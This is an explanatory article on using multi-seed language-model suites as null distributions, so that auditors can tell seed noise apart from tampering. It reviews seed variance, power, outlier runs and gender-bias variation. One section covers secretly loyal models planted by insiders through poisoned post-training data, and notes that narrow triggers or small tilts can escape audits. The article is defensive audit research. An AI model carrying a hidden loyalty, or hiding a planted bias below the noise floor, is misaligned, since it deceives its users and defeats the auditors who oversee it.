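# Multi-seed model suites as null distributions for detecting behavioural change in language models

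## Why an audit needs to know how much retrained models differ

A multi-seed model suite is a released set of language models that share their training data, code, architecture and settings and differ only in the random choices of the training run. Those choices are enough to make the models behave somewhat differently. Researchers built such suites to check whether a finding about one model holds for others of the same kind. The suites also show how much models differ when nobody has tampered with them, which an auditor who suspects tampering needs to know. Statisticians call such a baseline a null distribution, meaning the spread of a measurement across cases in which the change under investigation is absent.

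Suppose an auditor gives a new model 1,000 pairs of products, each with one product from a certain company and one from a rival, and asks which to recommend. The model picks the company's product in 58% of the pairs, while an earlier model from the same developer picked it in 52%. The auditor wonders whether someone tampered with the new model to make it favour the company. The six-point gap is evidence of tampering only if models trained without tampering rarely differ by that much.

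### Seeds, recipes and the stages of training

A developer builds a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers with one marked as better and raises the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

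Chance affects every stage of training. A random number generator sets the initial weights and shuffles the data, and the seed determines what the generator produces. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, identifies the same two sources of randomness in fine-tuning. RL adds another, because the model learns from randomly sampled answers.

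Varying only the starting weights or only the data order produces most of the spread in final loss that appears when both vary. The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used a small model with 300 million parameters and five training runs per setting. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did.

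A training run's recipe is everything about it except its random choices. Two models trained with the same recipe but different random choices are replicates of each other. One recipe can produce any number of models, and *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the training "procedure" from a single "artifact" it produces. This distinction matters to an auditor because tampering with training data changes the recipe, but the auditor has only one model from that recipe to examine, the suspect model.

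Changing a training recipe for legitimate reasons can also shift a brand preference. In the single-author preprint *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) studied three open models whose developer releases a copy after each stage of training. Parikh gave each copy a short list of brands in 26 product categories and measured the probability that it would pick one particular brand over the market leader, for instance Brooks over Nike for running shoes. Between SFT and DPO, that probability rose by 11, 16 and 24 points in the three models. The preference data contained almost nothing about brands. Parikh searched 260,000 answer pairs for one model family for requests for advice in these categories, and found only three preferred answers that led with the favoured brand. An auditor who compared two models trained on different preference data could therefore find a gap several times larger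 than six points without any tampering. The invented case therefore assumes that the developer meant to use the same recipe for both models, which leaves only chance and tampering as explanations for a gap.

### Three sources of variation

Some of the chance variation arises when a model answers questions. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws from them, so the same question can get different answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 evaluation runs for each of nine models, changing only the evaluation seed, which fixes the draw of answers and has nothing to do with training. On a mathematics test of 30 problems, scores varied by up to 15%. An auditor can reduce this variation by asking each question many times and averaging the results.

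The test items are another source of variation. The auditor could have written a different 1,000 product pairs, which would have given somewhat different rates. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from answers prediction noise and the variation from items data noise, and shows that the two variances sum to the total. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for error bars that cover both. In the invented case, with one answer per item, the simplest formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.4 points for the gap between the two models. Wang and Miller both recommend comparing the models item by item on the same questions, which usually narrows the interval. The wider interval already excludes zero, so by the usual convention the auditor may call the gap statistically significant.

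The auditor has established only that these two particular models differ. The error bar leaves out variation between training runs, because Miller's variance has terms only for questions and answers. Nobody can estimate that variation from these data, which come from one training run on each side. A larger test does not help. With 100,000 pairs, the interval would shrink to between 5.6 and 6.4 points, and the auditor would be almost certain of a difference that the seed alone may have produced. Two replicates nearly always differ at least slightly, so a large enough test will find a "significant" difference between them as well.

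An improvement measured with one seed can disappear when the models are retrained. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the true statement about an image. With one seed, enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%, and the 95% interval for the improvement (0.1 to 2.0 percentage points) excluded zero. When they retrained both versions with three new seeds, the average error rates were 3.97% for the smaller set and 4.03% for the larger. The interval did not account for variation between seeds because, as they write, "item intervals bound sampling error only".

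Variation from training can also be larger than the test's sampling error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a company preprint, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, while the error bar for a test of that size was 3.4 points either way. The typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. An audit therefore has to find the noise floor, the size of difference that retraining alone produces, separately for each measurement.

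Those results concern accuracy, not a preference like the one in the invented case. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer match in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They post-trained three models on survey questions, using three seeds, and recorded how often the answers sided with one political party's majority over the other's. Across models and combinations of stages, the typical standard deviation between seeds ran from 1.2 to 7.6 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is therefore roughly 1.7 to 10.7 points, so a six-point gap would be very unusual at the low end and ordinary at the high end. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the post-training covered only opinion questions, and the method, LoRA, trained only a small set of added weights. None of the figures transfers to a frontier assistant, but they make it unsafe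 to assume that a six-point gap is large.

Few developers measure how much large models differ when retrained, because of the cost. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across models trained with different seeds, and calls it too expensive to estimate at large scale.

### False positives and power

Suppose the developer in the invented case had the resources to train many replicates with the untampered recipe, and the auditor tested each on the same 1,000 pairs. The resulting rates would form the null distribution, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe as the results "produced by doing nothing at all". If those rates centred on 52%, how to interpret the suspect model's 58% would depend on how widely they varied.

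Flagging an honest model is a false positive. To keep false positives rare, the auditor fixes a threshold in advance, for example the rate that only one honest model in 20 exceeds. Statistical power is the probability that the audit flags a tampered model. If the planted data raise the rate by six points on average, tampered models will scatter around 58%, just as honest ones scatter around 52%, and some tampered models will fall below the threshold. The table shows the calculation for two invented spreads, assuming that the rates follow a bell curve and that there are enough replicates to know its width.

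| Standard deviation among honest replicates | Honest models at 58% or above | Threshold that one honest model in 20 exceeds | Tampered models that the audit flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 1 in 740 | 55.3% | 91% |
| 4 points | about 1 in 15 | 58.6% | 44% |

With the narrow spread, 58% is strong evidence that something other than the seed has changed. With the wide spread, the suspect model passes, but so would more than half of models with a planted six-point shift, so passing is weak evidence that only the seed has changed. Longer questionnaires would not fix this, because the spread comes from training.

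It is also far easier to add questions than training runs. Miller calculates that about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, but this calculation leaves out training variation. Using the spread they measured across training runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40 of each. Their estimate of the spread was imprecise. Three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

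### The insider and the unknown loyalty

The tampering at issue is what recent papers call a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive. The case relevant here is an insider at the developer who adds material to the post-training data to give the model such a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list insiders among the main threat actors, along with nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, and consider poisoned pre-training or post-training data the primary route of attack. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also names an AI company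 employee as a possible attacker. Policy Gradients, a policy publication, argues that a model that favours an AI company would be a serious problem across thousands of government workstations, and calls for federal agencies to test for it.

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of subversion, since standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. That is plausible for a large and uniform bias, but for a tilt of a few points it holds only if the evaluator knows the noise floor. Some favouritism is also normal. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude, the company's own product, in 92% of answers, against 15% for models from other laboratories. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI acknowledged that this was unintended, according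 to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*.

The invented case is easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor already suspects a particular company. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai* points out that auditors of deployed models do not know which entity a model is loyal to, or what triggers the loyalty. If the loyalty shows only under a narrow trigger, the average rate may not change at all, and comparison with replicates will reveal nothing unless the auditor happens to include the trigger. For broader loyalties, the research agenda proposes tests that cover many possible principals, each with matched controls (comparable questions about other entities).

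An auditor who measures 200 behaviours and flags whatever exceeds the one-in-20 threshold should expect about ten false alarms from a model nobody has tampered with, and the company at 58% may be one of them. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real tampering. The auditor also needs a null distribution for each behaviour, since their noise floors differ. One set of replicates can supply all 200 distributions, because the auditor can put every set of questions to the same models, including questions about principals whom nobody suspected at the time of training. The replicates are a clean baseline only if the insider's data was not also used to train them.

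## The released suites and what each one varies

The main multi-seed suites contain only pre-trained models, most of them small. Sellam and colleagues (2021) released the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of Google's early language model BERT. The Mistral project at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (2021), which is unrelated to the French company Mistral, produced ten versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten much larger models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, an existing family of open models.

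The table compares the designs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training or at its end.

| Suite | Models | Runs | What the seed changes | Checkpoints per run | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | BERT-Base, 12 layers | 25 | Initial weights and data shuffling | Final model, plus 28 earlier ones for five runs | About 1,728 TPU-hours |
| Mistral (2021) | GPT-2 Small (124M parameters) and Medium (355M) | 5 per size | Not specified | 610 | Not given |
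| Llama-2-7B runs of Madaan and colleagues (2024) | 7B parameters | 10 | Initial weights only | 21, not public as of 2025 | About 15,300 GPU-hours |
| PolyPythias (2025), main runs | Pythia at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 per size, including the original | Initial weights and batch composition | 154 | Not given |
| PolyPythias, separated seeds | Pythia at 160M | 3 and 3 | Batch composition only, or initial weights only | 154 | Not given |

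### Weight seed and data seed

The weight seed fixes a model's initial weights, and the data seed fixes the order of the training text. Sellam and colleagues varied both between runs, as did van der Wal and colleagues in their main runs. Madaan and colleagues varied only the weight seed, so their ten models received the same text in the same order. Stanford CRFM says only that each of its models has a different random seed.

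An auditor needs to know which seeds a developer varied, because a null distribution built from weight seeds alone omits the variation due to data order. It will be too narrow for a suspect model trained on data in a different order, and honestly trained models will cross the threshold more often than the auditor intended. For loss, the shortfall seems small, at about 7% of the standard deviation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, though five runs per setting are too few to measure so small a difference reliably. A brand preference might depend more on the order, for example on which articles about a company come late in training.

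In post-training, the data seed matters more. Replicates normally start from the same base model, so their starting weights are identical unless the method adds new ones, as LoRA does. The randomness then comes from the order of the data and, in RL, from the sampled answers. The nearest pre-training counterpart is a set of runs that differ only in the data seed, although those runs start from random weights rather than a trained model.

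PolyPythias includes six extra models at 160 million parameters that each differ from the original 160M model in one seed. Three vary only the data seed and three vary only the weight seed, according to EleutherAI's model card for *pythia-160m-seed1* and the notes on its *PolyPythias* collection page. These six are in addition to the fifty runs in the paper's title, which counts 45 new runs and five that already existed. Counting the original model in both groups, there are four models with the same initial weights and four with the same data.

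Four models are enough to reveal a very uneven split between the two sources, but too few to measure either one well. If the measurements are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from four runs is 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. It narrows to 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten runs, as in the main PolyPythias sets, and to 0.78 to 1.4 times with the 25 MultiBERTs.

### Why PolyPythias uses the term "batch composition"

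A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Documents vary in length, so Pythia's training software joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. The model processes a batch of 1,024 sequences before each update of its weights.

Van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order" because changing the seed changes the sequences themselves. The software they used shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences, so with a new seed a document gets different neighbours and may be split at a different place. If it had packed the documents first and shuffled afterwards, every model would have received the same sequences in a different order.

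The models still count as replicates because they all train on the same documents, the Pile, and only chance determines the packing. EleutherAI also publishes the shuffled index files for each seed. If two replicates diverge at some checkpoint, a researcher can use these files to reconstruct the text each model had been trained on by then.

### Which models count as replicates

The original BERT's training recipe differed from that of the 25 MultiBERTs, so it does not count as a 26th member. Its exact training text is no longer available, so Sellam and colleagues used a more recent collection gathered by the same method. They also used sequences of 512 tokens throughout, whereas the original run used 128 tokens for the first 90% of training. On most tasks the original model scored within the range of the 25 new ones, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse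 than they did on a reading-comprehension test called SQuAD. Sellam and colleagues say that either chance or the changed set-up could explain these differences. An auditor whose replicates only approximate the suspect model's recipe would have the same difficulty telling whether a difference came from chance or from the recipe.

The original Pythia models are better candidates, since van der Wal and colleagues kept the code, settings and data the same and changed only the seeds. They treat the original model at each size as "seed 0". But the published comparison seems to have used the wrong seed-0 models at the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M. According to *Pythia*, a third-party web note on the released files, the archived seed-0 results at these sizes came from models trained on a version of the Pile with duplicate documents removed, while seeds 1 to 9 used the standard version. EleutherAI's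 collection page is consistent with this, as it lists the deduplicated 14M and 31M models in place of seed 0.

The mix-up affects the paper's measure of inter-seed agreement, which compares each model with seed 0. At those two sizes, every such comparison partly reflects a difference in data. The standard models now have the plain 14M and 31M names, so new analyses can avoid the problem. A developer could make the same mistake with its own replicates if it identified them by name and didn't record each one's training data.

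Checkpoints do not add to the number of replicates, even when a suite has thousands, because successive checkpoints of one run share their starting weights and most of their training history. A checkpoint from the middle of a run was also trained differently from a finished model, since training usually reduces the learning rate (the size of each weight update) towards the end. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in one-billion-parameter models by comparing a model trained on 40 billion tokens from start to finish with the 40-billion-token checkpoint of a longer run. After the same SFT, the finished model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark within 16 attempts per problem, and the checkpoint solved 9.4%. Intermediate checkpoints can help an auditor find when two replicates began to differ, but the null distribution for a finished model has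 to be built from finished replicates.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, added one more 160M run to the Pythia family, with checkpoints as little as ten steps apart. The checkpoints cover the first 10,000 steps, whereas a full Pythia run has 143,000, so they too add evidence only about early training.

Stanford CRFM found that many of its early runs crashed because certain values in the model grew too large for the 16-bit number format. The team changed the calculation to prevent this but still suspected "structural flaws" in many of the runs that finished. It published the logs of the failed runs alongside the models. A suspect model that a company has put on sale must have passed some quality check, so its replicates should pass the same one. If the auditor kept replicates that the developer would have discarded, the null distribution could become too wide and hide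 a planted change.

### A large suite without a seed in its model names

Among these suites, EvoLM comes closest to modern practice in its training stages. Qi and colleagues trained over 100 models with one or four billion parameters, and put many of them through SFT and RL as well as pre-training. They released the models, the data for every stage and the code.

The models differ by design in their training recipes. A name such as 1B-160BT-8+42BT-100Kep1-100Kep16 gives the model's size, the amount of text in pre-training and in further pre-training on mathematics, and the number of examples and passes through them in SFT and RL, but it has no field for a seed. Two models with different names therefore have different recipes, and an auditor can learn little about variation due to chance by comparing them.

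Treating the whole collection as a null distribution would greatly overstate the noise floor. In one comparison, Qi and colleagues trained the same base model on 50 billion more tokens, using four different mixtures of mathematical and general text. After supervised fine-tuning, the four models scored between 15.2% and 21.0% on a test of school mathematics. Qi and colleagues attribute the differences to the mixtures. Some of the range may be due to chance, but one score per mixture is not enough to separate the two effects. An auditor who mistook this range for ordinary seed variation could dismiss a real shift of nearly six points.

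EvoLM could still become the basis of a post-trained multi-seed suite, because its data and code are public and another group could repeat one configuration's SFT and RL stages with new seeds. The suite would cover a narrow kind of post-training, since both stages used mathematics problems and RL rewarded only correct final answers. Qi and colleagues list instruction-following and safety training among the objectives they did not explore.

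### What the suites cost

Sellam and colleagues report that each MultiBERTs run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, so all 25 took about 43,000 TPU-hours. They also trained two more sets of 25 models on altered data for a case study on gender bias. That design resembles a controlled tampering experiment with replicates on both sides of the comparison.

Madaan and colleagues used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs for each of their ten runs. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 60 hours. That is about 15,300 GPU-hours per run and 153,000 in total. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because an A100 is much faster than a TPU v2.

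The model sizes give a rough estimate of the compute used to train PolyPythias. As a rule of thumb, training compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and each Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens. At the efficiency of the 7B runs, one 410M run would take about 1,300 A100-hours and all 45 new runs about 19,000, only about a quarter more than a single 7B run. Small models tend to use such hardware less efficiently, so the real figure was probably higher. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, citing limited computing resources, and the comparison shows why they could not have run many seeds at larger sizes.

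Because the full set of Mistral checkpoints came to 22 terabytes, Stanford CRFM at first made only a small part freely available and offered to mail the rest on external drives. Its *Download Models* page now lists all ten runs with links to their checkpoints.

Public weights let auditors test existing replicates for behaviours that earlier studies didn't measure. The ten 7B models would be the most useful for this, but in 2025 van der Wal and colleagues described the checkpoints as publicly unavailable. Without the weights, outsiders can use the published benchmark scores but cannot measure, for example, how much the models differ in their preference for one company's products.

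### From pre-trained replicates to a frontier assistant

If the auditor from the invented case tested the 1,000 product pairs on these suites, they would be measuring associations from pre-training text, which may differ from what an assistant recommends when a user asks for advice. BERT learns to fill in missing words, so the MultiBERTs cannot hold a conversation. The auditor would have to blank out the company's name in a sentence and compare its probability with that of its rival's name. With GPT-2 or Pythia, the auditor could compare how likely each model is to continue a sentence with one product or the other. EleutherAI warns that the PolyPythias models will not follow instructions as ChatGPT does.

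Madaan and colleagues trained the ten 7B models on 210 billion tokens. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. A 13-billion-parameter model that the same group trained on similar data improved suddenly after about 800 billion tokens. The ten replicates therefore show how much scores on this test vary among models that are mostly guessing, but not how much they vary among capable models.

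Even a large suite of pre-trained frontier models would leave out the chance variation that arises in post-training. This phase matters in the invented case because the insider adds material during it, and Parikh's results show that it can move brand preferences by more than ten points. For the audit, the developer would have to repeat its own post-training recipe on its own base model with several seeds, using data that the insider had not touched. None of the suites in the table includes such a set of runs, even for a small model.

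## How much pre-trained replicates differ in behaviour

Pre-trained replicates usually have similar average scores on standard tests, but they answer many individual questions differently, and their scores on narrow tests of behaviour can differ widely. A test for a planted brand preference is narrow, so an auditor cannot infer from small differences in average scores how much replicates would differ on it.

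### Average scores

The best figures on average scores come from the ten 7B models of Madaan and colleagues, which differ only in their initial weights. The table shows six of their benchmarks, with the standard deviation between seeds averaged over 21 checkpoints. The last column gives the standard error due to the choice of test items, calculated from their reported 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Items | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from test items |
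|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points | 0.47 points |
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Big Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
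| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.2 |

Two of these replicates would typically differ by less than a point on HellaSwag or TriviaQA and by about three points on COPA. COPA has only 100 questions, so each answer that changes with the seed moves the score by one point.

All ten models answered the same questions, so the choice of items cannot by itself explain why their scores differ. If the seed affected each answer independently, the standard deviation between seeds could not exceed the standard error, and it would shrink as the test grew. On MMLU and Big Bench Hard, the standard deviation between seeds is about one and a half times the standard error, which suggests that changing the seed shifts many answers in the same direction. Madaan and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as generally well below the 95% interval, but this comparison makes the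 variation look smaller than it is because the interval extends about two standard errors either way.

The variation between seeds also depends on the question format. In the standard version of MMLU, the model picks the letter of an answer. When Madaan and colleagues had the model rate the text of each answer instead, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points. An auditor who asks for "A" or "B" may therefore have a different noise floor from one who compares the probabilities of two product names.

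Madaan and colleagues scored the models both on whether they picked the right answer and on the probability they gave it. Using probabilities raised the ratio of the average score to the standard deviation between seeds on all ten benchmarks where they compared the two methods. On COPA it rose from 39 to 662. Much of this gain comes from measuring the score from zero, even though guessing between COPA's two options already yields a probability of 0.5. After subtracting the guessing level, switching to probabilities raises the ratio only from 14 to 46 on COPA and lowers it from roughly 390 to 230 on HellaSwag. Probabilities may still suit an audit better than choices, but the auditor would have to check how far tampering moves each type of score relative to its spread among replicates.

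A smaller experiment with three-billion-parameter models shows the same contrast between a broad average and a narrower test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short initial stage of training on artificial sequences helps a language model. Across three seeds, the models without this stage averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks, and the stage added 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed. On BLiMP, which tests grammar with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, the models without the stage differed by up to 1.6 points, and the apparent effect of the stage ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher using a single seed could therefore have concluded that the stage harmed grammar or that it helped.

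### Agreement on individual questions

Two models with the same average score can get different questions right. Cohen's kappa measures how often two models give the same answer, corrected for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each model picks each option. Kappa is 1 when all answers match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. If two models each spread their answers evenly over four options, they would match on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they match on 62.5%.

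Van der Wal and colleagues measure inter-seed agreement in the PolyPythias by the kappa between each model and the seed-0 model of the same size. On two sets of school science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. They suspect the early peak is an artefact, because at that stage all the models choose the same wrong answers by default. A final kappa of about 0.5 means two finished replicates give different answers to more than a third of four-option questions, although their accuracy is generally consistent. The mix-up over the seed-0 models may have lowered kappa somewhat at 14M and 31M.

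In the invented case, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two honest models that each favour the company in 52% of the 1,000 pairs still make different choices in about 250 of them. Their overall rates match because the disagreements cancel out. For the rates to differ by six points, roughly 155 of the disagreements would have to go one way and 95 the other. Independent changes in single answers would very rarely produce such a split. It becomes likely only if the seed can shift many related answers in the same direction.

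### Behaviours that the training data leave open

The best-known example of replicates behaving differently comes from fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pre-trained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On new MNLI examples, the models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts such as shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. On pairs of this type, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

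A model can do well on MNLI either by using grammar or by counting shared words, so the training data do little to favour one over the other. McCoy and colleagues think that training has many equally good end points and that chance determines which one a run reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues found that models using grammar and models relying on shared words lie in separate regions of low loss. If a behaviour divides replicates into two such groups, a normal distribution fits them poorly, and a handful of replicates might all come from one group. An auditor could then mistake an untampered model from the other group for a tampered one.

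McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, while Sellam and colleagues also varied the pre-training by fine-tuning each of the 25 MultiBERTs five times. On MNLI, pairs of models that differed only in fine-tuning seed agreed on 93.6% of examples, and pairs that differed in both seeds agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, those figures fell to 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on these items varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pre-training seeds.

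In both tests, also changing the pre-training seed raised disagreement by about half, from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS. Models that shared a pre-trained model therefore already showed most of the disagreement. Replicates of a post-training run also share their base model, so they may not be much more alike than models with different pre-training seeds.

Data order alone can also produce large differences on a narrow test. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows nine PolyPythias variants at 160M on sentences in which a name occurs twice. For part of their training, these models do worse than chance because they prefer the repeated name. At the low point, accuracy ranged from 14.7% to at least 36.3%. Three of the nine share initial weights and differ only in data seed, and they scored 30.7%, 19.3% and 36.3%. The effect had the same direction in all nine, and replacing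 the repeated name with another always weakened the wrong preference. An auditor could therefore be more confident about whether a behaviour normally appears in replicates than about how strong it should be. However, these scores come from a brief phase of training, and finished models may differ less.

### Gender bias: differences between models or a poor test?

The MultiBERTs provide the most detailed evidence about a social preference. Sellam and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of each pre-trained model to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. They then tested each resulting system on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations, to see whether it links pronouns to occupations by gender. The bias score is the correlation between the system's gender leaning for each occupation and that occupation's actual gender balance in United States labour statistics. A score of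 zero means the two have no linear relation.

Accuracy was steady across pre-training seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this range came from the classifiers, which had their own random seeds. To separate the two sources, Sellam and colleagues averaged the scores of five classifiers for each pre-trained model, which gave 0.45 ± 0.11. They then averaged random sets of five drawn from all the classifiers, regardless of pre-training seed, which gave 0.45 ± 0.05. If the pre-training seed did not matter, the two spreads would be about the same. Most of the variation between the per-model averages therefore came from pre-training.

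A follow-up experiment trained 25 classifiers on each of five pre-trained models. Four of the models now had closer scores than before, so part of the earlier gap between them had come from having too few classifiers. Seed 1 still differed from the rest. Its average bias score was 0.571, against 0.368 for seed 0, a difference of 0.203 with a p-value of 0.009. That p-value probably overstates the evidence, since five models make ten possible pairs and seed 1 was visibly the outlier. A simple correction for ten comparisons would raise it to 0.09. The comparison across all 25 models does not depend on the choice of a pair, so it is better evidence that pre-training seeds affect this score.

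Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variation between seeds when they measured gender bias in the PolyPythias with three other benchmarks, but they interpret it differently. They suggest, but do not test, that the variation reflects unreliable benchmarks, with too few or badly written items, rather than real differences in bias.

The objection could also apply to Winogender, which covers only 60 occupations, although the test that compared seeds 0 and 1 resampled the occupations as well as the classifiers, so its p-value allows for their small number. Poor items are harder to rule out, because two models may differ consistently on Winogender without differing in how they treat men and women in other situations. Neither paper checks whether a model that scores high on one bias test also scores high on others. The two papers also studied different kinds of model with different tests,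 so both could be right about their own results.

It is useful for an auditor to know which explanation applies, because a longer questionnaire narrows the spread only if the spread comes from having too few items. The auditor could check by splitting the questionnaire at random into two halves. If replicates that score high on one half also score high on the other, the differences come from the models.

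### Differences in next-token probabilities

Cohen's kappa registers only which answer a model picks. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared all the probabilities that replicates give to the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For models A and B in a given context, it is

KL(A‖B) = Σ p_A(s) log [p_A(s) / p_B(s)]

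where the sum runs over every possible next token s. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. It grows when A gives substantial probability to tokens that B considers unlikely. With only two possible tokens and natural logarithms, a model at 60/40 has a divergence of 0.02 from one at 50/50, and a model at 90/10 has a divergence of 0.37.

Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of replicates and over 4,662 tokens from text that the models had not trained on. They used five PolyPythias seeds at each size. Their results fall into four phases:

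1. Until about step 16, the models give nearly the same probability to every token, so they resemble one another because they have learned almost nothing.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, they learn how common each token is and become much more alike.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use the context, each in a different way, and quickly grow apart.
4. From about step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again.

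Prediction error fell throughout, even in the third phase, so replicates can become better at predicting text while becoming less similar to one another. Fehlauer and colleagues found much the same pattern with the grammar pairs of BLiMP. In the MultiBERTs they could observe only the last two phases, because the suite has no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000.

Larger models reconverged faster in the final phase. The smallest ones hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The result at 410M may understate the trend, because four of the ten possible pairs among its five seeds include seed 3, which van der Wal and colleagues classify as an outlier.

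The average also hides large differences between words. Replicates agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" or "of", but on rare words they ended training further apart than they had started. They differed more on content words than on function words, and the 410M models were at least as far apart on every type of noun, including proper nouns, at the end of training as at the start. Company and product names are proper nouns, and many are rare, so a low average divergence over ordinary text would be a poor guide to how much replicates differ in the brands they name.

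### Outlier runs

Some training runs go wrong without crashing. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for such runs in the PolyPythias by checking whether each run's final accuracy on four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. They found two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M parameters. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

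One failed run can account for most of the variance in a small set of replicates. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a regression to the average accuracy of the ten 410M runs, measured in standard deviations from their mean. It predicts −2.8 for seed 4, −0.6 for seed 3 and between 0.3 and 0.5 for the other eight. The fit is almost perfect (R² = 0.99), so these predictions should be close to the actual values. On that basis, seed 4 accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. A null distribution that included it would be far wider than one built from the eight ordinary runs.

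Other researchers have treated such runs as failures. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) attributes the unusual behaviour of 410M seed 3 to a training failure rather than ordinary variation between seeds. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) leaves out one of Stanford's five GPT-2 Medium runs because of a known problem. An auditor who excludes a run needs a reason, such as a loss spike, that does not depend on the behaviour under audit. Otherwise the auditor could make almost any suspect model look abnormal by discarding the replicates that resemble it.

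Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early signs of failure in the weights. They reduced each checkpoint to statistics such as the average size and variance of its weights, then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in sequence. The two outliers left this sequence long before their accuracy was affected. However, the researchers could not use this as an early warning, because they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

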